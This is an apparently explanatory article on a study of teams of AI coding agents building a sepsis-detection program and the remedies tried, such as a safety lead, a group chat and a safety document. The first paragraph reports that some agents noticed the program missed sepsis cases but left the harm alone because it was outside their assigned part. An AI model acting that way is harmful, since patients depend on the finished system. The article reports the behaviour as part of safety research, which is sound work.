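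The researchers then had another Claude model read the agents' logs. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to discover that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents noticed the harm but left it alone because it was outside their assigned part.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Appointing one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, brought testing, discovery and repair back to roughly the single-agent pattern. So did a group chat, but a safety document that the manager wrote for everyone did not. An analysis across all five models found a different effect on the final program.

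| Arrangement | Increase in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the increase explained by testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, not significant | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The document made the final program somewhat safer without making the agents check more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it led the agents to choose more cautiously in their own parts. The group chat changed the agents' behavior but did not reliably improve the result. Only the safety lead and the document together consistently closed the gap on this task.

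Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, and even when their instructions emphasized safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. The remedy that worked best was to give one named agent both the duty to check the whole program and the power to fix it.

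This differs from social loafing, because the agents' work was split and nobody had the job of checking how the parts behaved together. The school strike in Minab is a closer parallel, if reports are right that an analyst's note never reached the people who selected targets. In both cases, someone could do an assigned job properly and the overall result could still be dangerous.

The explanation is less certain for other tasks. When agents built a system for recommending news articles, teams again did worse on safety, but differences in testing, discovery and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The annotating model was also given the outcome of each sepsis run, which may have influenced its reading of the logs, although it had to support its conclusions with quotations.

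Earlier experiments with human pairs suggested that people keep up their effort when each is answerable for their own checks. The safety lead role extends this accountability to the whole product, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested this role only with Claude agents. A human safety lead would have the further problem that eight agents can change a program faster than one person can read it.
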